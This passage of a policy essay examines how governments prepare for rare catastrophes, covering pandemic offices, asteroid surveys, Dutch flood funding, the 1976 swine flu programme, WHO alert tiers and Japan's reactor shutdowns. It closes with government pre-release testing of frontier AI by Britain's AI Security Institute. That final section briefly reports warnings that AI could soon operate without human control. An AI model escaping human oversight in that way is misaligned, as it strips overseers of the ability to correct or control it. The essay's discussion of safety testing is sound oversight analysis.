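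A regulator criticized as both too strict and too lenient has not necessarily found the right balance. In the late 1990s both criticisms of the NRC were partly right, because it was strict about paperwork at well-run plants and lenient with some plants that were getting worse.

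## Keeping the body funded and ready when nothing happens

A reactor regulator has applicants who need licences and pay fees, so it has work and income even in a year without accidents. A pandemic office or an asteroid survey has no fee-paying applicants. It depends for money on politicians who will probably leave office before a disaster happens, and who can spend its budget on something else without many people noticing.

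### Why governments neglect remote risks

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a disaster that hasn't happened in living memory. Wiener (2016) calls this the "unavailability heuristic" in *The tragedy of the uncommons*. The public often worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, but Wiener argues that experts worry more about rare catastrophes.

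He names two other causes. One is "mass numbing", in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. The other is "underdeterrence", in which the threat of punishment or damages is too weak to make people careful. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a laboratory with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

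Wiener's title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which, for example, fishermen ruin a shared fishery because each gains by catching more. A society can learn to manage a fishery by watching the fish disappear, but it can't learn that way from a catastrophe that happens once. He thinks this is a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty, which Sunstein emphasised. His argument would still apply if we knew the exact probability. Wiener also warns that a badly chosen precaution can create another catastrophic risk.

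Another cause of neglect is that most of the benefit goes to other countries. If a telescope costs $1 billion and prevents $2 billion of expected losses worldwide, it is worth buying for the world as a whole. But even a country that would bear a quarter of those losses would gain only $500 million, so no country would recover the cost by buying it alone.

Expert warnings may fail for a related reason. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models a group whose members all add to a shared danger and hear from an expert whose claims they cannot check. The expert cares about everyone's welfare, so each member suspects the expert of exaggerating. When the group is large or the damage is low, members ignore the expert and act on what they already believed. The result is theoretical and depends on the advice being impossible to check. Asteroid warnings partly avoid the problem because other astronomers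 can recalculate the orbit.

Much of the benefit also goes to later governments. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a president who serves four years has a 96 percent chance of leaving office before it happens, but the cost of preparing for it appears in this year's budget.

Finally, successful prevention has no visible result. Michael Leavitt, the US health secretary in 2007, said that everything done before a pandemic "will seem alarmist" and everything done after one "will seem inadequate" (Oxford University Press blog, 2021).

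### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters encourage this neglect. They combined county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of natural disaster damage and federal spending, which they split into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself across elections, adjusting for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

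The table gives federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The preparedness figures exclude a fire department grant programme that grew rapidly after the September 2001 attacks. Including it raises the 2004 figure to $3.55.

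Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, and each extra vote cost the government roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the top of the 95 percent confidence interval was only about a seventh of the estimated effect of relief spending.

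Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in the next four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Their margin of error implies that the first figure could be anywhere from roughly $1.60 to $13, so even the low end covers the cost. These are averages, and the next project would probably prevent less damage per dollar if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.

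The data also cast doubt on two explanations for why voters ignored preparedness. If they ignored it only because a later president got the credit, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. They did not reward large projects either, although these are easier to notice. Voters did reward relief paid to individuals, but not relief that went to a whole community, such as money to clear debris. Part of the apparent indifference to prevention may therefore be indifference to public goods in general. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward a grant to strengthen their own house.

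The study covers fairly ordinary disasters. In 95 percent of cases, the county had suffered at least one event that did $50,000 of damage in the three years before the election. If voters don't reward protection against floods they have seen, they seem unlikely to reward it against something they have never seen, but Healy and Malhotra did not test this.

A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Support was even higher in Los Angeles County, which the work would hardly protect. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents in late 2006 named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern, though some of the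 fall is explained by the difference between the two questions. After a hurricane in 1965, the government planned to finish better levees by 1978, but the date slipped to 2008, three years after Katrina.

Other crises follow the same pattern. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, donors delivered most of the money they had promised for the emergency but not what they had promised for the recovery. Chatham House, a British research institute, finds that crises create brief opportunities for reform, which governments mostly use to strengthen existing institutions.

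### Two offices in the White House

The Ebola epidemic also led President Obama to create a directorate for global health security in the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. In 2018 the Trump administration dissolved it and moved some of its staff and duties to other directorates. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, later argued that this had removed duplication without losing expertise. Obama's staff also left a written playbook for outbreaks. According to a Politico report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), Trump's staff were briefed on the playbook in 2017 and then set it aside.

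After Covid-19, Congress tried to make the next office harder to close by creating it in law. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 established the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, whose director is supposed to be the president's main adviser on pandemics. The office helped manage outbreaks of bird flu and mpox and compiled a list of what the government was spending on drugs, vaccines and tests. Accounts of its size range from 15 to more than 20 staff.

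The office had six staff left when Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and all of them had gone by the end of June, according to a Think Global Health article by one of the office's former leaders. Gerald Parker, who led a separate biosecurity team at the NSC, resigned in July. In May 2026 the law creating the office was still in the U.S. Code, but the office had no staff.

In July 2026 the White House appointed Sara Brenner, an official on loan from the health department, to lead the office. By then the country had experienced a record measles outbreak, and Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that she was its only health official. *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker kept by the health policy research organisation KFF, lists her as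 director and the post of global health security coordinator as vacant.

The White House says three of its councils share the work of preparing for pandemics. Former officials told NOTUS that this was inadequate. They have an interest in defending the kind of office they worked in, but one of them described a specific problem, saying that the new rules on gain-of-function research were overdue because the people responsible for them kept leaving.

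Think Global Health cites a chance of more than 1 in 4 that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 will occur within ten years. That is about 3 percent a year, so a government that leaves the office empty for a year has about a 97 percent chance of seeing no such pandemic that year. Leaving it empty is still a poor gamble, because if a pandemic like that would cost the country $10 trillion, the expected loss is about $280 billion a year. An office that cost $10 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 1 part in 28,000.

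Both offices were created after an epidemic and lost their staff within a few years, as the theory of neglect predicts. However, Trump was president when each lost its staff, so we can't tell from these cases how much was due to fading memory and how much to his own preferences.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain kept its pandemic planners and had them rehearse, but it was still unready. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans could not meet the extreme demands of one. The government did not publish the report until October 2020. By June 2020, it had completed only 8 of the 22 recommendations, partly because it had moved officials to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union.

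In July 2024 the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's main plan, from 2011, dealt with influenza. The planners had concentrated on coping with large numbers of sick and dead people and had given too little thought to stopping the spread, so they had barely considered mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns.

Better funding would not have corrected that assumption, and rehearsing the plan could have strengthened it. An exercise mainly tests whether people can carry out a plan, so someone also has to ask what would happen if the disease behaved differently than the plan assumes.

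### The search for asteroids

In 1998 NASA adopted a target of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It met the target slightly late, announcing in 2011 that it had passed 90 percent. In 2005 Congress set a harder target in law, requiring NASA to find 90 percent of objects more than 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. NASA had found only about 40 percent by then, and the share is still below half.

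The main difference was cost. Existing telescopes could find most of the large objects, but the smaller ones are much fainter and more numerous. Congress set the 2005 target without providing the money to meet it. NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on the search in 2009, though this rose to about $40 million by 2014.

NEO Surveyor, the space telescope designed to meet the target, will detect asteroids by their heat. In 2022 NASA delayed its launch by about two years to pay for other missions. The agency later set a budget of about $1.2 billion and committed to a launch by June 2028, while aiming for September 2027. The telescope should find about two-thirds of the objects over 140 metres in the first five years of its survey.

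The delay is unlikely to harm anyone. Nugent and colleagues give a rate of 9 impacts in 100,000 years for objects of this size. At that rate, even if NASA finds 90 percent of them 20 years late, the chance that an undiscovered one hits the Earth in the meantime is only about 1 in 1,000. A missed deadline therefore leads to a budget dispute in Washington that few voters hear about.

### Laws and protected money

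The American cases show that a law alone is weak protection. NASA met a target that was not in statute and missed one that was, and Congress created a pandemic office that a president could leave empty. A law lets critics point to a missed date or a vacant post, but someone still needs both the money and a reason to do the work.

The Dutch flood system provides both funding and readiness. Under a law in force since 2012, a government commissioner proposes a flood protection programme every year, and ministers present it to parliament with the budget. The Delta Fund pays for the work. It provides more than €1 billion a year on average, and its plans extend over a decade ahead. Regional water boards, which collect their own taxes, pay half the cost of strengthening the main dikes. A minister who wants to cut the programme has to do so openly, against the published advice of the commissioner,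 whose only job is to defend it.

Successive coalitions have kept the programme going, which is good evidence that the arrangement lasts but weaker evidence that the fund is the reason. About a quarter of the Netherlands is below sea level, so voters there know that the protection is for them. The flood standards and their 2050 deadline also let the commissioner show when work is behind schedule. A fund for protection against asteroids or engineered pathogens would have less public support, so a cabinet could abolish it more easily.

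Protected money also does little if nobody checks what it buys. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by congressional auditors, says the US health department gave states and other jurisdictions almost $900 million in fiscal 2024 to prepare for emergencies. The auditors still had to recommend that the department collect and analyse information on whether the recipients could do what was expected of them. Without such information, it is hard to defend a programme against proposed cuts. The White House proposed cutting several programmes in its 2026 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

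### Registers, reports and exercises

A national risk register lists the emergencies a country could face, with estimates of their likelihood and harm. Britain has published one since 2008. It put pandemic influenza near the top for years, but the country was still not ready for a pandemic. The 2017 edition said an influenza pandemic might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while another emerging disease might kill up to 100. Covid-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had based the figure of 100 on outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola, which other countries had contained. Using a single "reasonable worst case" for each hazard can therefore lead planners to overlook the dangers they most need to consider.

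In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 similarly required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND wrote the assessment, published in October 2024. RAND covered the hazards listed in the Act, with artificial intelligence as the emerging technology, and judged that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

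The Act also calls for a strategy to meet the basic needs of civilians after a catastrophe, and for an exercise to test it. Unlike an assessment, these steps could themselves protect people. But the Act created no standing body to carry them out, and it requires a new assessment only every ten years. NASA missed the deadline for its search even though outsiders can check a measure of its progress every year.

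Reporting duties have a similar limit. *Congress Builds a Safety Net (Part 2)*, from Malone News, an opinionated newsletter that favours keeping the pandemic office, says the 2022 law requires the office to report to Congress every two years. This duty can embarrass a president who neglects the office, but the office cannot write the report if it has no staff.

The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that Britain hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings within three months, and bring in outsiders to challenge the plans. It also called for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. These proposals address what went wrong after Cygnus. If the government had published the findings in early 2017, members of parliament could have spent three years asking about the unfinished recommendations.

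### Everyday work

Staff stay in practice most reliably when their weekly work resembles what they would do in an emergency. The centres that calculate asteroid orbits check new discoveries all year, so they used familiar methods when 2024 YR4 appeared. Dutch water boards manage canals and pumps in ordinary weather. The White House pandemic office dealt with several outbreaks in two years, but this regular work didn't save it. Friedrichs, its director, told Brenda Goodman of CNN that his team had worked "very much behind the scenes". That may have helped it coordinate other agencies, but it also meant few people noticed when the team had gone.

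Healy and Malhotra describe a more visible programme. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats' vote share rose by 1.9 percentage points more in these places than in other counties. Other differences between the counties could explain this, so it is only weak evidence that voters will reward preparation they can see. President Bush's administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the programme had reportedly helped to limit.

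In 2029, asteroid scientists will have an unusual chance to remind the public of their work without a disaster having to occur. The asteroid Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres from the Earth on 13 April, and billions of people should be able to see it. The Global Challenges Foundation notes that the UN has named 2029 the International Year of Asteroid Awareness and Planetary Defence. If NASA keeps to its schedule, NEO Surveyor will be in space by then, still searching for asteroids that Congress wanted found by 2020.

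## Avoiding overreaction and living with false alarms

An institution that keeps its staff and funding long enough will eventually raise an alarm, and that alarm will probably be false. When forecasters correctly warn of a 1 percent chance of disaster, as they might for an asteroid impact, nothing happens about 99 times in 100.

Warnings that usually prove false can still be worth acting on. Suppose one warning in a hundred is followed by a disaster, and each warning leads a government to spend $10 million on precautions that would avert $2 billion of losses if the disaster came. Responding to a hundred warnings would then cost $1 billion and avert $2 billion of losses on average. After most warnings, though, the public would see only that officials spent $10 million and nothing happened.

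A harmless outcome is very weak evidence that a warning was wrong. Suppose a critic thinks the true chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1 percent, as the forecasters claimed, or 1 in 10,000. If no disaster follows, the critic should lower the probability that the forecasters were right from 50 percent to 49.8 percent. Even accurate forecasters have a 37 percent chance of issuing 100 warnings of a 1 percent risk without a disaster (0.99¹⁰⁰). By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 harmless warnings to show with 95 percent confidence that 1 percent was too high.

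It makes more sense to judge a decision by what officials knew when they made it than by whether the disaster happened. A precaution that proved unnecessary was still justified if it cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. The decision was bad if officials exaggerated the probability, did more than they needed to, or carried on after the evidence had changed. In *Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009), the physician Harvey Fineberg compares critics of such precautions to someone who advises against insuring a house this year because it won't burn down. That person is right in most years, but going without insurance is still foolish.

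### The American swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 hundreds of recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, caught influenza. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that he and three others had swine flu, a relative of the virus that had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918. Few people under 50 had any immunity to it.

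*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the next administration's health secretary, reconstructs what followed. By early March investigators had found one death, 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had been infected, all in the one camp. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the number infected at more than 200. Searches in the rest of New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no other human outbreak.

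The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody stated a number at the meeting. Few expected anything as deadly as 1918, partly because doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed influenza. Some experts also believed that pandemics came every 11 years and that one was due soon, but this theory later proved useless for prediction.

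Within three days David Sencer, the CDC's director and former chair of the committee on the Apollo quarantine, had written a memorandum warning of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and asking for a "go or no go" decision on vaccinating all 213 million Americans. The decision was due in two weeks because manufacturers grow the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". In five days, officials had come to describe a modest chance of a pandemic, probably a mild one, as a certain catastrophe. President Ford announced the programme later that month, and Congress provided $135 million.

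One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, because a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. A senior colleague also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

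The programme ran into trouble before vaccinations began. Trials showed that children needed two doses. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, which then refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them against lawsuits. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by vaccines, but an official in the Surgeon General's office had sent it back with the note "This is not a problem." Congress passed a liability law in August.

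Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three people over 70 with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million people of that age had been vaccinated, more than 100 would have died within a day by coincidence. Officials could have published that figure in September, but they feared that discussing such deaths would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

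A rarer problem, Guillain-Barré syndrome, ended the programme. The syndrome causes paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal. In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported a case in a vaccinated patient, and more reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. The CDC examined the dates for 60 vaccinated patients and found that 48 had fallen ill between 8 and 28 days after the injection, whereas coincidental cases would have been spread more evenly. Officials could not yet state the risk on a consent form, so they suspended vaccination on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as had been vaccinated in any earlier flu season.

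*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) describes later surveillance that found 1,098 cases of the syndrome from October to January, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. The extra risk for adults was just under 1 case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 extra cases in a program against a swine flu that never spread.

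### Making a vaccine and using it

Fineberg says the programme's "fundamental strategic flaw" was to treat making, testing and delivering the vaccine as a single decision. The government had to order the vaccine in March, but it could have waited until the autumn to decide whether to inject people, after six more months of looking for cases.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how different the two decisions were. Suppose a pandemic would kill 50,000 Americans. Vaccinating everyone beforehand would save 25,000 of them, while stockpiling the vaccine and starting vaccinations after a second outbreak would save 20,000. The vaccine cost about $100 million to make. Even at a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, a stockpile would save an expected 400 lives at $250,000 each, which was a good investment.

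Vaccinating early would save another 5,000 lives if the pandemic came, but it would expose people to side effects even if no pandemic came. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of dying from vaccine-related Guillain-Barré syndrome at 1 in 2 million, or 100 deaths among 200 million people.

| Chance of a pandemic | Extra lives saved by vaccinating early | Deaths from the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1,000 | 100 |
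| 2 percent | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 percent | 5 | 100 |

An adviser who put the chance at 20 percent could reasonably have wanted to vaccinate early. By December, after ten months without another outbreak, the chance was surely far below 2 percent, so it was right to stop. In March nobody knew the risk of the side effect, but that uncertainty was a reason to delay injecting healthy people, as Alexander had argued.

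Sencer and Millar, who both helped run the programme, wrote 30 years later that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they accepted that the decision to begin vaccinating deserved "serious question and debate". Their best argument concerns speed, because the stockpile would have saved far fewer than 20,000 lives if states had needed six months to organise after a second outbreak. But leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that two months would have been enough.

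The World Health Organization's (WHO) decision to wait and see in 1976 looks wiser in hindsight, but *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) traces it to limits on what WHO's member states could produce. The outcome alone does not show whether a decision was well judged, even when the threat turns out to be harmless.

### How WHO declares an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a government that detects an unusual outbreak must answer four questions. Is the impact serious? Is the event unexpected? Could it spread abroad? Could it lead other countries to restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

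WHO's Director-General can then declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General hears from the affected country and consults a committee of outside experts chosen for that outbreak, but does not have to follow the committee's advice. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, which governments can decline to follow.

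The regulations set no numerical threshold for declaring an emergency. They also provide no lesser alert for a committee to recommend when it finds an outbreak worrying but not yet an emergency.

WHO first used this power on 25 April 2009, for a new H1N1 influenza that had appeared in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June it raised its separate pandemic scale to the top level, phase 6. The phases measured a virus's spread, not its severity, and most patients recovered easily. But some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and used about 6 million.

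Critics accused WHO of creating a scare, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced the organization. Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, two Canadian doctors quoted in Inside Story, made a milder charge, blaming "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They also complained that WHO had removed severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared.

In 2011, an independent committee chaired by Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for using complicated pandemic phases, lacking a consistent measure of severity, and keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the virus, but researchers later estimated that it had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people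 in its first year. The alarm about its spread was therefore correct, but many rich countries responded more strongly than its severity warranted.

WHO acted too late on Ebola. It reported the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died in West Africa. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. Internal emails published by the Associated Press showed that senior officials worried in June about angering the affected governments and harming their economies. In 2015 an independent panel called the delay unjustifiable and recommended adding an intermediate level of alert.

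WHO's committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was split over whether to call it an emergency. Its members also asked for an intermediate level of alert. The Director-General reconvened the committee a week later and declared an emergency on 30 January, by which time confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to 7,800. Think Global Health lists WHO's delayed assessment among the criticisms that led member states to renegotiate the regulations. But a later inquiry found that many governments did little in February even after the declaration. They paid more attention on 11 March, when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic, although the word had no legal effect.

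A second tier, the "pandemic emergency", took effect on 19 September 2025. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes it as the new highest level of alert. Under the definition in the Council of the European Union's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, the event must already be an international emergency, be caused by a communicable disease, and have spread widely or be at high risk of doing so. It must also overwhelm health systems and cause major social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of both, and require an especially broad international response. Governments that did not reject the changes by 19 July 2025 accepted them by default. The United States and a few others rejected them, which the South Centre (2025), a research organisation for developing countries, calls misguided.

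The new tier gives legal meaning to "pandemic", the word governments responded to in March 2020. However, the amendments added this tier above an emergency, although the committees of 2014 and 2020 had needed one below it.

### The fear of crying wolf

The usual objection to frequent warnings is that people stop listening, and the evidence for this is mixed. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people in the Carolinas who had faced two hurricanes in one summer, and found that an unnecessary evacuation order for the first had little effect on who left for the second.

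The opposite danger is that officials who fear blame or embarrassment over a false alarm will wait too long for more certainty, leaving less time to respond if the threat is real. The delay might last several years for an asteroid, and it lasted several months for Ebola in 2014.

The criticism of 2009 may partly explain why WHO was too cautious in 2014, but WHO had also cut its emergency staff for lack of money, and the emails were mostly about the reaction of African governments. Whatever the cause, a yes-or-no system makes officials more hesitant, because their first public step is a very large one. A smaller first step would let them act on weaker evidence without risking their credibility.

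### Japan's closed reactors

Leaving a precaution in place can also be an overreaction. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's other reactors shut down one after another, mostly for routine inspections, and local and national authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two later ran for about a year, but none restarted under new safety rules until August 2015.

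Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied whether closing Japan's nuclear plants had caused deaths. Utilities had replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices, by as much as 38 percent in some regions and much less in others. The economists used these differences to estimate how far people cut their electricity use when prices rose, and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They put the extra deaths at about 1,280 from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which have 28 percent of Japan's population.

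They compared this with the toll of the accident, about 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, Neidell and colleagues wrote that the higher prices had probably killed more people than the accident within four years, if their results held for the whole country. Simply scaling up the figure for the cities would give about 4,600 deaths nationwide. But homes, incomes and winters in the big cities differ from those elsewhere, so the national figure is much less certain. The government was also urging people to save electricity, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of price. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from pollution caused by burning more fossil fuels.

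The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with deaths from the accident. That comparison was wrong because closing other reactors could not save anyone who had already died. The deaths from higher prices should be weighed against the accidents that the closures might have prevented.

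Keeping about 50 reactors idle for four years would mean 200 fewer reactor-years of operation. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, that avoids a 2 percent chance of an accident. If the accident were as deadly as Fukushima, the closures would save an expected 27 lives. Japan's record of one accident in roughly 1,500 reactor-years implies a 13 percent chance and about 180 lives saved. Even at that rate, an accident would have to kill almost 10,000 people for the closures to prevent as many deaths as the study found they had caused in the 21 cities.

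Shutting the reactors for several months to inspect sea walls and backup power was still reasonable. In 2011 nobody could be sure which other plants had the same weakness, and the regulators had lost the public's trust. But the shutdown had no end date, and officials did not have to compare the danger of each reactor with the harm of leaving it closed for another winter. They could also have helped poor and elderly people pay for heating.

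### Safeguards against overreaction

The 1976 programme shows the value of separating preparation from action. Preparation is usually cheaper and easier to reverse, so it can start when the probability of disaster is lower. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine in March and tied its use to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Publishing that trigger in advance would have answered the worry about vaccine sitting in a refrigerator, because everyone would have known when it would be used.

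There should be several graded steps between preparation and full action. Before a full emergency, a health agency might send investigators to an outbreak, then release money for treatment centres, and only later advise travellers to stay away. The steps have to be based on the right measure of the threat, as WHO's phases in 2009 were not. Fineberg would ideally rate a pandemic threat by its likelihood, expected scale and expected severity. A virus that is almost certain to spread but rarely kills needs a different response from one that is unlikely to spread but kills a third of its victims.

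Fixed review dates help officials notice when the reasons for a decision no longer hold. Congressional auditors recommended them after the swine flu programme, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought a date alone was not enough and wanted officials to write down every assumption behind the original decision. These included mundane ones, such as one dose per person and three months to vaccinate everyone. Trials that summer disproved the one-dose assumption for children. At each review, officials should also have to answer Alexander's question about what evidence would change their course.

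Governments owe compensation to people harmed by a precaution, because those people took the risk partly for everyone else's benefit. It need not be expensive. If a vaccine seriously injures 1 person in 100,000, paying each victim $500,000 costs $5 per vaccination. Since 1988 the United States has compensated people injured by routine vaccines from a fund paid for by a small tax on each dose. Compensation also makes a programme easier to defend and puts the cost of its side effects in the government's accounts, where a minister will see it. Owners of reactors shut down as a precaution and researchers with suspended projects have a weaker claim, since they imposed a risk on others, but paying some of their costs could make them more willing to report problems.

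Finally, officials need to publish the conditions for standing down before they raise the alarm, or at least soon after, as asteroid scientists did with their all-clear for 2024 YR4. Sencer and Millar observed that a programme is especially hard to stop once a president has announced it. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, which forces a regular review. But without a stated condition for ending the alarm, officials can keep renewing it at each review. WHO declared the spread of polio an international emergency in May 2014, and the declaration was still in force more than ten years later.

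## The government bodies that now watch advanced AI

Reactor regulators and flood authorities have decades of experience, but the first government body for testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) opened in Britain in November 2023. This body and its American counterpart have access only to models that companies agree to share. The US government and the European Commission can keep a model off the market, but the US government has done so without a clear procedure, and the Commission could not enforce its rules on these models until August 2026.

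### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and reports its findings to developers and ministers. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the body's original name, argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. For example, testers must know how to make a nerve agent to check whether a chatbot's instructions for making one are correct.

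AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, and the government calls it the best-funded body of its kind. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruiting skilled engineers on lower pay than companies offer. AISI's routine work keeps it in practice, as it does for the centres that calculate asteroid orbits.

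AISI's great weakness is that no law entitles it to see a model. On 1 September 2026 the American developer Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first Anthropic release for which AISI was left out of the pre-release tests. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

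According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the White House wanted the review to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with foreign partners. This is a fair argument if a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, because a government would want to repair its own computers first.

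But a second team of testers can find what the first one missed. If each team has a 70 percent chance of finding a serious flaw, and their chances are independent, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one finds it. When the American review comes first, this benefit remains only if the company also waits for the British results before releasing the model.

AISI regained its access 17 days after Politico's report. It went without access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after the model's launch. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he told Bloomberg that countries relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

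A short delay does little harm to AISI's knowledge of general trends. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. Even if the length doubles every five months, it grows by only about 8 percent in 17 days.

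Selective access is more harmful. If 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and AISI is refused access to only 5 models, all of them dangerous, it will find 5 dangerous models among the 95 it tests and think the problem is about half as common as it is. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told members of parliament in September that it could still test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", citing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its release. Testing such models is enough to follow the industry's progress, but it won't reveal a danger found only in a model that AISI never sees.

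Parliament could make access a condition of selling AI in Britain, as the head of one British data company has suggested. This would help if a company were reluctant, but it would help less if the White House objected, because a company that received contradictory orders from the two governments would probably give up its British customers rather than defy its own government.

### How independent AISI is

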